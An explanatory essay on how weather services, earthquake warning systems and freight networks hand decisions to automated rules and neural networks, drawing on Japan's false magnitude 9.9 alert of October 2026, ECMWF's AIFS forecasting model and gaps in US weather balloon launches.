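# Automated Global Infrastructure and the Decline of Human Decision-Making

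## How infrastructure comes to run with fewer human decisions

Weather services, freight companies, cloud providers, stock exchanges, and operators of electricity grids and satellites increasingly leave operating decisions to machines, without a person making or checking each one. Much of this automation is decades old and follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some of it now uses neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data. Japan's earthquake warning system mostly follows written rules, and a recent mistake there shows how widely the effects of one machine decision can spread.

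At 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency's automated system warned the public of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, larger than any earthquake instruments have recorded. The actual earthquake was magnitude 6.9, about 160 kilometres deep and near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026). The warning forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, but the strongest shaking in Japan was 1. Millions of mobile phones sounded the alarm, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had retracted a public warning.

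The Japanese weather agency's earthquake warning system detects the first faint tremors, estimates the earthquake's position, size and likely shaking, and issues a warning if the forecast reaches "lower 5" on the intensity scale, as Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) explains. The agency's monthly table, 気象庁's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026), lists three public warnings in June 2026, which went out 4.7, 6.6 and 10.2 seconds after detection, too soon for anyone to usefully review the estimates.

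Other machines then acted on the warning. A railway protection system cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the bullet-train line running west from Tokyo, and stopped trains in both directions for about a quarter of an hour. Such warnings also pass through a national relay to every prefecture and municipality, according to a drill notice from Japan's internal affairs ministry, 総務省. In the drill, 718 local governments were to pass the message on to residents by means including loudspeakers that start automatically. However, according to headlines in ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026), the mobile network Docomo did not deliver the October warning because it misread data in an unfamiliar form.

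Infrastructure is a shared technical system, such as a power grid or a weather network, on which many other activities depend. European law uses the narrower term "critical infrastructure", which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) summarises as physical or virtual assets or systems that are essential to vital functions of society. A 2022 EU directive lists eleven critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, drinking water and space.

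Infrastructure is planetary-scale when it operates across borders, has many owners and has no single operator. Japan's warning chain has many owners (the agency, phone companies, railways and town councils), but it is a national system with one agency at its centre. Google's Android alerts reach people in countries such as Venezuela that have no warning system of their own (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*), but one company runs them. Container shipping, weather observation and the internet meet all three conditions.

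The design theorist Benjamin Bratton popularized the phrase "planetary-scale computation", mainly through the 2016 book *The Stack*. Bratton's model has six layers (earth, cloud, city, address, interface and user), which together form an "accidental megastructure". Some writers use "planetary" much more broadly. In *Planetary Platform Automation*, Sherman uses "global" for politics, culture and territory, and "planetary" for processes that join geology, biology and technology. Sherman argues that people should deliberately automate more of the Earth's management, for instance by letting carbon output set prices. The geologist Peter Haff has a related idea, the "technosphere", which is a human-made system with its own dynamics. Who owns and operates existing systems is a separate question from whether either idea is right.

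### The control loop

Automated infrastructure runs on control loops. In each cycle the system measures a state, estimates what is happening, chooses an action and carries it out.

Someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air temperature near the wall, and the controller smooths the last few readings into an estimate for the room, say 19.3 degrees. It compares this estimate with a rule that turns the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5, a gap that keeps the boiler from switching on and off too often. Because the estimate is below 19.5, a relay starts the boiler. The room warms, the next reading is higher, and the cycle repeats. After that single human decision, the controller may make thousands of its own before anyone changes the setting.

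A freight network has the same four steps, spread over many companies. Suppose a retailer is waiting for a container. The ship's transponder, the scanners at the port gate and the stock counts in the warehouse supply the measurements. Software uses these to estimate that the ship will dock fourteen hours late and that the shops will run out of the product on Thursday. It then chooses among a later truck, a rail slot or a transfer from another warehouse. To carry out the choice, it sends messages to a haulier or a terminal, where people or machines move the goods. The haulier's systems treat the new booking as a measurement and start a cycle of their own. Errors are harder to notice here than with a thermostat, whose owner can feel whether the loop is working. Each company sees only its own part of the network, and a bad estimate may take days to show up as an empty shelf.

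In the October warning, the loop went wrong at the second step. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪*, traces the error through the agency's three statements that day. The software calculated the magnitude as if the earthquake were in the Pacific, east of Kamchatka, using a formula meant for earthquakes in Japan. It then forecast the shaking as if an earthquake of that size had struck near the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan. After that, the third step worked as designed. The forecast was over the threshold, so a warning went out, and anyone auditing only the threshold rule would have found nothing wrong.

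Timing also matters, because a loop can correct an estimate more easily than it can undo an action. In August 2026 an earthquake of magnitude 4.7 struck Yibin in China's Sichuan province, and a Chengdu laboratory, the Institute of Care-life, sent users an alert for magnitude 7.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) lists the automatic estimates: 7.7 at five seconds, 6.4 at six, 3.7 at seven, 4.1 at eight and 3.9 at sixteen. Waiting two more seconds would have removed most of the error, but in a real disaster it would also have given people two seconds less warning. The system's designers had to settle that trade-off in advance.

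### Levels of automation

Engineers can automate each step of the loop without automating the rest. A smoke alarm measures and estimates, but the people in the house choose what to do and do it. A motorised valve that an operator opens from a control room automates only the action. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. These stages closely match the four steps of the control loop, and a designer can choose a high or low level of automation for each.

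The idea of high and low settings came from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) proposed in their work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The 2000 paper restates the scale for the choice of action, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
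| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single number for how automated a whole system is can mislead. On 16 October, the same message led to quite different degrees of automation for different recipients. For someone in a Tokyo office, a machine did the sensing and estimating, but the person still had to get under the desk, while on the Shinkansen a machine also cut the power.

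Most public discussion uses three coarser terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect (level 5). With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in; level 6 is the clearest case. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person is in a position to step in before the effect. Levels 7 to 10 are harder to place in these categories, because a report that arrives after the action is useful only if there is still something left to stop.

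Sharma and Pursiainen match typical infrastructure tasks to these positions. They place people out of the loop for balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow to do it. They place people on the loop for predictive maintenance and steady operation, and in the loop for restoring service after a failure, because a wrong move there could do serious physical harm. They add a fourth position, human in command, for people who set the machine's goals, limits and escalation rules. A system may use several positions at once or switch between them as conditions change.

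An organisation chart can hide whether a person actually has control over a decision. Agency staff were on duty on 16 October, and they cancelled the warning eight minutes after it sounded on phones. But they were out of the loop when it was sent, and however attentive they were, they had no time to stop it.

### Rules, optimisers, neural networks and agents

The way a machine reaches its decisions determines what a person could check, given the time. Four kinds of software make most of these decisions.

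Fixed rules are the oldest way to automate a decision. An engineer writes "if the forecast intensity reaches lower 5, send a warning", and anyone with access can read it. It is harder to tell how a large number of rules will interact, or whether the running program still contains the rule as written. In July 2020, the Japan Meteorological Agency's system issued a false alarm after taking an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 for one of 7.3. The agency then stopped using stations more than 700 kilometres from the source to calculate magnitude. As 春夏冬 recounts, that safeguard was not working when the system issued another false alert in October 2026. Engineers got it running again that evening and replayed the earthquake, and the system issued no warning. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports the findings of 17 November that a programming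 defect had let two calculations use different epicentres, and that human error during a system update had undone the distance limit.

In June the system had already mistaken waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines for a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Japan, as the agency admitted in 気象庁's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026). Its rules, written for nearby earthquakes, had failed on a distant one. That mistake produced only a lower-grade forecast, and its mechanism may well have been different.

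Optimisation software works from a goal and a set of limits. A haulier might ask for the cheapest set of routes that delivers every parcel by six o'clock and keeps every driver within legal hours. The program searches a vast number of combinations and returns a plan. It is easy to check that the plan respects the limits, but much harder to explain why a driver got a particular route, because each route depends on all the others and a small change in the orders can rearrange the whole plan. The more serious errors tend to be in the goal. For example, if the goal doesn't account for driver fatigue, the program can produce plans that exhaust the drivers.

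Neural networks have no written rules for people to read. Training adjusts a large number of internal values until the outputs fit past examples, so people check a network mainly by running it on cases whose answers they know and counting the errors. These tests can show that a network is more accurate than the rules it replaced, but they offer much less assurance about an event unlike anything in the data. Sharma and Pursiainen's main worry is that infrastructure crises are often events that past data represent badly, and that a system facing one may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Their concern is reasonable, though the October warning shows that hand-written software also fails on unusual inputs.

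An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out many steps toward a goal. An agent assigned to restore a failing online service might read error logs, restart a server, change a setting, test the result and try something else. Each step can look reasonable even when the steps together do damage, and the agent may take different steps if it attempts the same job again. A reviewer therefore needs a full record of the steps and has to know what the agent had permission to access. Testing a single output is often enough for a neural network that forecasts demand, but it covers very little of an agent's behavior.

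Working systems mix the four. A freight company may use a neural network to predict demand, an optimiser to plan routes and a fixed rule to block any plan that overloads a truck. Sharma and Pursiainen cite technical guidance from the international standards body ISO on the same arrangement in safety engineering, where conventional safety functions surround AI-controlled equipment. Calling such a system "AI-run" gives little idea of which part made a given decision.

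### Workers, decisions and supervision

People tend to use the word "automation" for three different changes: fewer workers, fewer decisions by people, and less supervision of the decisions machines make. Even the standard definition combines some of them. Sherman gives it as the delegation of "human labor, decision-making, or production process to machines".

The number of jobs, the decisions left to people, and human supervision of machines can change independently. When ports adopted shipping containers in the second half of the twentieth century, they needed far fewer dockworkers, but people still planned the loading and drove the cranes, so hardly any decisions passed to machines. A warehouse can keep all its workers but install software that tells each one which shelf to visit next, a decision the workers used to make themselves all day. Supervision can fall with no change in jobs or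 decisions. If an operator reconfigures a system from level 7 to level 8, so that it reports its actions only when someone asks, the same staff remain and the machine makes the same decisions, but people see fewer of them.

Employment figures are therefore a poor guide to who decides, and the number of automated decisions is a poor guide to how closely people watch them. Automation can also add decisions that nobody made before. Japan opened its automated earthquake warnings to the general public in 2007, and no official had ever been able to issue one five seconds after the first tremor. In cases like this, people may make as many decisions as before, but a smaller share of all the decisions that keep a system running.

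## Observing and forecasting the atmosphere

A weather service measures the atmosphere, estimates its state and predicts what will happen next. Unlike a thermostat, it can't change what it measures, so its work ends with a forecast or warning that people have to act on. Machines now make nearly all the decisions involved in estimating and predicting. People still make many of the decisions at the start and end of the process, where they launch balloons and decide whether a storm is dangerous.

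### From a balloon to a tornado warning

The temperature reading five kilometres above Dodge City, Kansas, on a spring morning comes from a radiosonde, a small disposable instrument package that hangs below a weather balloon. It measures temperature, pressure and humidity as it rises, according to *Upper Air Observations* from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service. KCUR's *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts* (2026) reports that the balloon is about five feet wide at launch and nearly 25 feet wide when it bursts, around 100,000 feet up. Launching one usually takes at least two people, and wind makes it harder. People therefore decide whether this first step happens, but the instrument measures and transmits without them once the balloon is up.

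Software at a forecasting centre then checks the reading. It tests whether the value is physically possible, agrees with nearby readings, and is reasonably close to what the last forecast predicted. If the reading fails, the software rejects it or gives it less weight. Staff choose the limits and keep lists of instruments they no longer trust, but they don't look at the readings one by one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, counts about 60 million quality-controlled observations a day, which one person checking one every second without a break would need almost two years to get through.

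Even 60 million readings leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the new observations with a short earlier forecast, taking account of how much confidence each source deserves, as Dance (2025) describes it. For a single number the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the earlier forecast put the temperature above Dodge City at −12.0 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and the balloon reports −10.5 °C, with a typical error of half a degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate moves from the forecast toward the observation by the fraction

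K = (forecast error)² ÷ [(forecast error)² + (observation error)²] = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

The gap between them is 1.5 degrees, so the new estimate is −12.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = −10.8 °C. A less reliable balloon reading would have changed the estimate less.

ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does this for the whole globe at once. It takes the observations from a 12-hour window and searches for a starting state that stays fairly close to the earlier forecast and from which the physics model, run forward, passes close to every observation at the time the instrument made it. Because the method includes estimates of how errors in one quantity correlate with errors in another, the Dodge City reading also changes the estimated temperature over neighbouring counties, as well as the wind and humidity. Meteorologists call the result the analysis. Scientists designed the method and chose the error estimates, but software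 makes every individual adjustment.

To turn the analysis into a forecast, a physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions in every cell change, a few minutes at a time. A neural network can now produce the forecast in a quite different way. With either method, no person intervenes between the analysis and the finished forecast maps.

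At the end of the forecasting process, people still decide whether to alert the public. In the United States, forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center decide whether to issue a tornado watch, which means that tornadoes are possible across a wide area. Forecasters at a local office decide whether to issue a warning, which means that a tornado is imminent or already on the ground. On 4 June 2026 a tornado touched down in Riley County, Kansas, with neither in place. JC Post's *NWS explains lack of advance warning before Riley Co. tornado* (2026) quotes an email in which the Weather Service explained that forecasters had put the tornado risk at 2% and did not believe the threat justified a watch. The service added that some tornadoes form so quickly that it relies more on spotters than on radar. Residents phoned the emergency line, and their calls were the only source of warning for people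 farther along the storm's path. Dispatchers activated the sirens, but they stayed silent because of a blown fuse.

### Automatic stations and suspect readings

Machines have also taken over most of the measuring on the ground. In the 1990s the Weather Service and the Federal Aviation Administration began installing the Automated Surface Observing System (ASOS), whose sensors and computers report temperature, wind, pressure, visibility, cloud and precipitation. ASOS uses an older, rule-based form of automation. The agencies wanted uniform, continuous observations from more places and also planned to replace human observers at several hundred weather offices and airports.

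An early audit for the US Congress, GAO's *Weather Forecasting* (1995), found that six of the system's eight sensors, all but those for pressure and visibility, missed key specifications. The wind sensor was inaccurate and had trouble in freezing conditions. The rain gauge under-reported heavy downpours, snow could block the sensor that identifies rain and snow, and the freezing-rain sensor had failed its acceptance tests. The temperature and dew-point sensor and the cloud-height sensor broke down too often.

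The specification required an average of 2,190 hours between critical failures and 8,760 hours (one year) between critical errors. In winter tests in 1994, the stations averaged 1,200 and 2,800 hours. Those figures excluded failures and errors that human observers had caught and corrected. Including them lowered the averages to 730 and 1,680 hours, so the observers' corrections had masked a good part of the stations' unreliability. The programme's manager told the auditors that newer data showed 3,055 hours between failures, but GAO rejected the figure because the data omitted the harshest winter weather and two of the troublesome sensors. The programme office had not measured the time between failures before deployment because it relied on the contractor's model to predict it.

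The visibility sensor met its specification, but an airline dispatcher cited in the audit described an ASOS station that reported visibility as worse than it was for four hours before anyone caught the error. Several flights were cancelled needlessly in that time. Observers at such stations were still responsible for correcting mistakes, but they no longer took their own observations every hour, so they had less reason to look outside and notice that the machine was wrong. This problem can appear on the first day of automation, before observers have lost any of their skill.

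The system was still new when GAO reviewed it. Only 47 stations were providing official observations, and none had yet replaced a human observer. NOAA officials broadly agreed with the findings but said they were already working on the problems and that some users' complaints mattered more than others.

Some of the gaps in automated observation persisted. *The Impacts of Automation on Present Weather–Type Observing Capabilities*, a later journal article, compares reports of weather type from 1979–88, when people made all these observations, with reports from 2005–14, when the full network was running. By then more than 900 stations had replaced most of the human observers. The stations could report as often as once a minute, more often than any person would, but they had trouble recognising drizzle, freezing drizzle and ice pellets. Freezing drizzle matters a great deal to pilots because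 it coats aircraft in ice. The agencies therefore kept observers at roughly 130 airports with heavy traffic or other special needs, where they add missing observations and correct the stations' errors.

At the other airports, unreported freezing drizzle looks the same as no freezing drizzle. This also complicates climate research, since a fall in reports after the 1990s may be due to the change of observer rather than the weather.

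Software can also treat a correct measurement as an error. The standard example is the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station had fallen steeply. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In the popular version, NASA's software discarded the low readings as impossible, and the agency missed the hole until the British team found it from the ground.

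NASA's scientists tell it differently. According to the historian Erik Conway's *Atmospheric Science at NASA* (2008), the software flagged ozone values below 180 Dobson units as suspect but did not delete them (about 300 is typical worldwide). In 1984 the team noticed a mass of flags over Antarctica in the data for October 1983. They checked the values against a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed around 300, so the satellite appeared to be at fault. The ground figures later proved wrong. The team had already submitted its finding to a conference planned for August 1985 when the British paper came out.

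The scientists had an obvious interest in this version, but the conference submission supports it, as does NASA's ability to map the hole quickly from data it still had. The popular story is therefore wrong about the readings being deleted, but right that the limit reflected past observations and that a real, alarming change first appeared in the records as a list of probable errors. The software kept the readings and flagged them, as a cautious designer would want. People then had to notice the flags and choose between two instruments that disagreed, and a bad ground reading misled them for a while.

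### A neural network that depends on a physics model

ECMWF has run a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), as a full operational service since 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The network takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one current and one from six hours earlier. Each gives temperature, wind, humidity and the height of the air at 13 pressure levels, along with conditions at the surface. The network uses these to predict a snapshot for six hours ahead. It then repeats the step with its own output as the latest snapshot, reaching a ten-day forecast after forty steps.

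The network's first stage condenses the input, which has points roughly 31 kilometres apart, onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points. Sixteen layers then pass information between these points, so that a low-pressure system over the Atlantic can affect the forecast for Ireland. The last stage converts the result back to the finer grid, and no stage contains an equation for how air moves.

Training had two phases. The first trained the network to make six-hour forecasts using data from 1979 to 2022 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running data assimilation over old observations. After each batch of forecasts, the training program measured the squared error and adjusted the network's internal values to reduce it, repeating this some 260,000 times. The second phase used ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 and trained the network to forecast from its own predictions,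 first for six hours and eventually for 72. This prepared it to handle inputs containing its own errors, which it would otherwise have first received in real use. Training took about three days on a supercomputer. The finished network produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

Training a network to minimize squared error tends to make it smooth out extremes. If the network predicts a band of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, it is penalized twice, once where it predicted the rain and once where the rain fell. A blurred, weaker band receives a smaller penalty. An early version of AIFS predicted too much light rain and too little heavy rain. It also predicted negative rain quite often. Physics-based models have built-in limits that normally prevent such errors, but a network has them only if someone adds them. Moldovan and colleagues added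 a final layer that turns any negative amount into zero, and another that stops rain from convection (rising warm air) from exceeding the total. Because these layers were in place during training, they also helped the network learn to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

In a comparison that Niels Bormann and colleagues at ECMWF published in 2026, AIFS's errors were mostly 10 to 25% smaller than the physics model's in the middle and upper troposphere, the layer where weather happens. This extends forecasts for the northern mid-latitudes by about half a day, so a forecast for five and a half days ahead is about as good as the physics model's for five. The gain was larger in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. Some of this advantage may come from the design of the test. To save computing time, the team ran the physics model on a grid of about 27 kilometres instead of the 9 used in operational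 forecasts. Most of the test months were also in 2022, a year included in the training data. Higher up, in the stratosphere, AIFS was mostly worse.

However, AIFS has replaced only the forecasting stage. The stage before it is unchanged, and both of AIFS's opening snapshots still come from 4D-Var, which runs on the physics model. The network also learned from decades of past analyses that physics models helped to produce. In *ECMWF Updates* (Sleigh, 2026), a presentation to users, ECMWF's machine-learning team calls this a "hard dependency".

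That arrangement caused a failure in the run-up to May 2026, when ECMWF was preparing cycle 50r1, a new version of its physics-based system with improved data assimilation. Tests showed that the new analysis was more accurate than the old one, but AIFS's forecasts became significantly worse when the team started AIFS from it.

The network's forecasts probably got worse with the better analysis because it had trained on the old analyses, including whatever small, regular faults they had, and the new one had different characteristics. Similarly, a person who has learned to add two kilos to the reading of a faulty bathroom scale will get the wrong weight once the scale is repaired. A physics model also has settings that people tune to its inputs, but its equations hold whichever analysis it starts from, and the network has no equivalent.

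ECMWF trained AIFS further on analyses from the new cycle, and it regained its skill. The new physics cycle and the retrained network, AIFS version 2, went into service together on 12 May 2026. The public never received the degraded forecasts, because staff had tested the two systems together before the change. Separate tests would have missed the problem, showing only an improved analysis and an unchanged network. Sleigh now expects that upgrading the physics-based system will very probably require upgrading AIFS too, so AIFS, though cheaper and faster, has added a step to maintaining the physics-based system.

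Losing observations also changes the analysis, which raises the question of whether a neural network's forecasts degrade more than a physics model's when instruments fail. Dance wrote in 2025 that researchers did not yet know how to measure the value of particular observations to such networks. This matters because a new satellite can cost billions of pounds. Bormann and colleagues at ECMWF compared the two kinds of model by removing one type of observation at a time, producing new analyses without it and starting both models from them. Both models' forecasts got worse. They worsened most over the northern hemisphere when all "conventional" data (from balloons, ground stations, ships, buoys and aircraft) were removed, and over the southern hemisphere when microwave measurements from satellites were removed.

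When the observations were removed, AIFS usually lost more accuracy than the physics model did, and in the tropics the percentage increase in its error could be twice as large. The team offers two reasons: a model that adds few errors of its own is more sensitive to errors in its starting point, and a network can perform unexpectedly badly on inputs unlike those in its training. AIFS still forecast better than the physics model without the observations, because its original lead was larger than its extra loss. This is reassuring about losing one type of instrument, but the experiment did not test larger losses.

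ECMWF is also working on a way to remove the dependency altogether. AI-Direct Observation Prediction trains a network on historical observations to predict later ones, without using an analysis at any point. The network starts from the latest instrument readings and can produce a forecast for any location, including places where no instrument measures the quantity being forecast. In one demonstration, ECMWF's prototype, GraphDOP, used scattered wind observations from about 12 kilometres up to produce a complete map of the wind at that height a day later. In another, it predicted how the microwave signal from polar seas would change during a rapid freeze, apparently because it had learned enough about ice from the signal alone, without any data labelled as sea ice.

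The centre is pursuing this partly to improve accuracy, simplify the path from research to daily use, and avoid repeating the trouble over cycle 50r1. By April 2026 the prototype was producing real-time temperature forecasts that staff could compare with those of the other two models, but it has not replaced either. Tony McNally, who leads the data assimilation work, told users in the same presentation that independent machine-learning systems were not yet proven in operational use, and that only the physics-based approach could supply the full range of products at the resolution people need.

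Direct forecasting would also remove a useful check on sensors. Software now compares each reading with a physics-based forecast before using it. This reveals drifting sensors, because their readings repeatedly differ from the forecast. A network that works from raw readings would have to learn which instruments are unreliable or get that information from separate software. Staff would also lose the analysis, a single picture of the present atmosphere that they can inspect when a forecast goes wrong.

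### Hurricanes and the official forecast

AI has made some of its clearest gains in hurricane forecasting. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. It predicted storm strength, which AI models used to predict poorly, about as well as the center did. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks it among its best tools.

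Forecasters write the official forecast after studying many computer models, which have included AI models since June 2025. If Lowry's figures are right, they would have predicted storm paths more accurately by copying DeepMind's track than by blending it with others and adding their own judgement. They could not have been sure of that at the time, because part of one season contains few storms, and a single storm that a model predicts badly can change the averages considerably.

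The forecasters still decide the storm's official predicted path and strength, which stretches of coast to put under a watch or warning, and how to describe the danger from wind and flooding. The center publishes these decisions under its own name, which affects who is accountable when a forecast is wrong. Local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation. A more accurate track forecast helps with each of these decisions, but it doesn't determine how many unnecessary evacuations are acceptable for each necessary one.

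Forecasters outside the government rely on the model too. In early November, the Hurricane Center gave a Pacific storm system near Hawaii a high chance of developing. Alan Gerard, a retired Weather Service meteorologist, used DeepMind's forecasts to tell his newsletter readers that the system would probably stay fairly weak and keep moving west (Gerard, 2026, *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*).

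### The missing balloons of April 2026

For much of 2026, the American weather balloon network had large gaps every morning. The Weather Service had lost about 15% of its staff to job cuts and buyouts the year before, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026). Launching balloons takes staff, so offices across much of the central and western United States moved the standard 1200 UTC launch (7 a.m. in Kansas in spring) to 1800 UTC, when enough people would be at work. CIMSS's *Using Satellites as Profiling Alternatives When Radiosondes Aren’t Flying* describes the change and shows that most of the missing morning balloons went up at the later time.

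On the morning of 13 April 2026, no weather balloons went up from an area about 1,000 miles across, centred on the Southwest. Early that day the Weather Service saw almost no chance of tornadoes in east central Kansas, and its afternoon forecast still predicted none, according to Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*. Storms were already forming when the delayed balloons went up in the early afternoon. Five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City that evening, and one hit the town of Ottawa.

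Forecasters usually issue a tornado watch hours ahead. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), members of Congress complained that the watch for the storms that hit Ottawa was issued 30 minutes before the first tornado touched down. The storms injured three people and killed nobody. Local forecasters issued a warning several minutes before the tornado reached Ottawa, and KCUR reports that the warning probably saved lives.

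The Weather Service denies that its forecasts have suffered. It told KCUR that almost all of its "approximately 92" launch sites were working normally, with only a few missed launches, that its models were improving each year, and that "NOAA's weather model performance shows no evidence of degradation". But in May the Office of Rep. Sharice Davids' *Davids Renews Calls for Answers After 25 Missed Weather Balloon Launches* (2026) reported that Kansas sites had missed the standard morning launch on 25 of the previous 30 days. The two claims are compatible if the service counts a site that launches at midday as working normally, but it did not explain how it counts.

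The statement about model performance may also be true without addressing the complaint. Faster computers and more satellite data can raise average accuracy over a whole country and many months, even while forecasts for one region on certain mornings get worse. Forecasters also use balloon data directly, reading the profile of temperature, humidity and wind above a site to judge whether storms could grow and rotate. A measure of model accuracy would not reflect the loss of that profile.

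It is much harder to show that the missing balloons caused the missed forecast, because nobody can rerun the model with readings that were never taken. Dineen says only that the gaps "could have contributed", and forecasters have missed tornadoes on days with full data. ECMWF's experiments show that removing conventional observations harms forecasts over the northern hemisphere, but they removed all balloon, aircraft and ground station data at once and measured errors from two days ahead. A gap in one country's morning launches is a far smaller loss, and forecasting a tornado the same evening is a different problem. Gerard, a persistent critic of the delays, calls the evidence about the effect on models mixed. He is more confident that the gaps made it harder for people to prepare morning forecasts and weakened their trust in both the data and the models.

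The gaps closed suddenly. In early November, Gerard noticed that balloon data had covered nearly the whole mainland every morning since the 1st, and former colleagues told him that an order had gone out several weeks earlier. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* confirmed that offices across the country were to return to the schedule from before the 2025 cuts. Alaska's longer-running gaps appear to continue, and weather that passes over Alaska often later affects the rest of North America.

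During the shortage, NOAA also began buying observations. EHN's *Staffing cuts push NOAA to buy weather data* describes a "data-as-a-service" arrangement in which companies own and run balloons, buoys and drones and sell the agency only the readings. At least a dozen government launch sites, including Kotzebue in Alaska, were idle at the time. NOAA has since signed a contract with the engineering company KBR to obtain many kinds of commercial observations, and it expects the deal to reduce its dependence on equipment it owns and operates, according to Meteorological Technology International.

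The best-known supplier is WindBorne Systems, an American company whose balloons stay up far longer than the government's. An ordinary radiosonde balloon rises, bursts and falls within a few hours. WindBorne's balloons have no engine and steer by changing height to find a wind blowing the way they need to go. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye*, the company steered one into the eye of a typhoon in 2026, where few aircraft reach, and won a US Air Force deal that could be worth $49 million. WindBorne also runs its own AI forecasting model, so it can both collect the observations and sell the forecast.

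Balloons like these can measure the air over oceans, where governments launch very few. Gerard welcomes them as a supplement to the public network, and former NOAA officials have warned against using private data as a substitute for it. The main difference is how much control the agency keeps. An agency with its own launch sites can order launches to resume on a given date, as the Weather Service did for 1 November, while one that buys readings instead is limited by its contract. If the supplier fails or raises its price, the agency may no longer have the staff and equipment to resume its own launches.

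### Methane alerts from satellites

Satellites can also detect pollution, and automated detection has moved well ahead of the human response. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that often escapes from oil and gas sites through leaks or unlit flares. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs a Methane Alert and Response System that searches data from more than a dozen satellites for large plumes. Some of these satellites scan the whole globe at low resolution to show which regions to examine, and others have high enough resolution to identify a single well or flare. A neural network picks out likely plumes from the images, and analysts check each one before UNEP notifies the government and, where it can, the company. UNEP can't make anyone act on these alerts.

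For a long time, hardly anyone responded to UNEP's methane alerts. Its 2024 report, *An Eye on Methane*, counted about 1,200 alerts over two years and responses to roughly 1% of them. By the next edition, in October 2025, the total had passed 3,500 and the response rate had risen to 12%. A response may be just a reply with some information about the source, and UNEP had confirmed repairs or other reductions in a few dozen cases at most. In one case, in Algeria, the operator stopped a leak after the alerts that had been running since 1999. UNEP compared the benefit to taking half a million cars off the road.

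## Moving goods through warehouses, ports, roads and seas

Software now makes most of the small, frequent decisions in freight, such as when to reorder a product and which robot should fetch it. Software that predicts an empty shelf can also order the stock to refill it. People still make most of the large commercial decisions and do most of the driving, sailing and lifting, where a mistake can kill someone.

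### From a sales forecast to a delivery

Suppose an American retailer sells a Chinese desk lamp from a warehouse near Fort Worth, Texas. It sells 40 a day on average, and a new batch takes 36 days to arrive. Automatic ordering software has to place the next order while enough lamps remain to last until delivery, with some to spare in case sales are unusually high. A common rule is:

reorder point = (average daily sales × delivery time) + safety stock

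The first part is 40 × 36 = 1,440 lamps. The safety stock depends on how much sales vary and how often the retailer is willing to run out. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 15 lamps, and one day's sales don't affect the next, the total over 36 days has a standard deviation of 15 × √36 = 90. To have enough stock in 95% of cycles, the retailer needs about 1.645 times that, or 148 spare lamps. The software therefore reorders when stock falls to 1,588.

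Delivery times vary too. If their standard deviation is five days, the combined standard deviation is √(90² + (40 × 5)²), or about 219 lamps, and the safety stock rises to about 361. Variation in delivery times adds more to the safety stock here than variation in demand.

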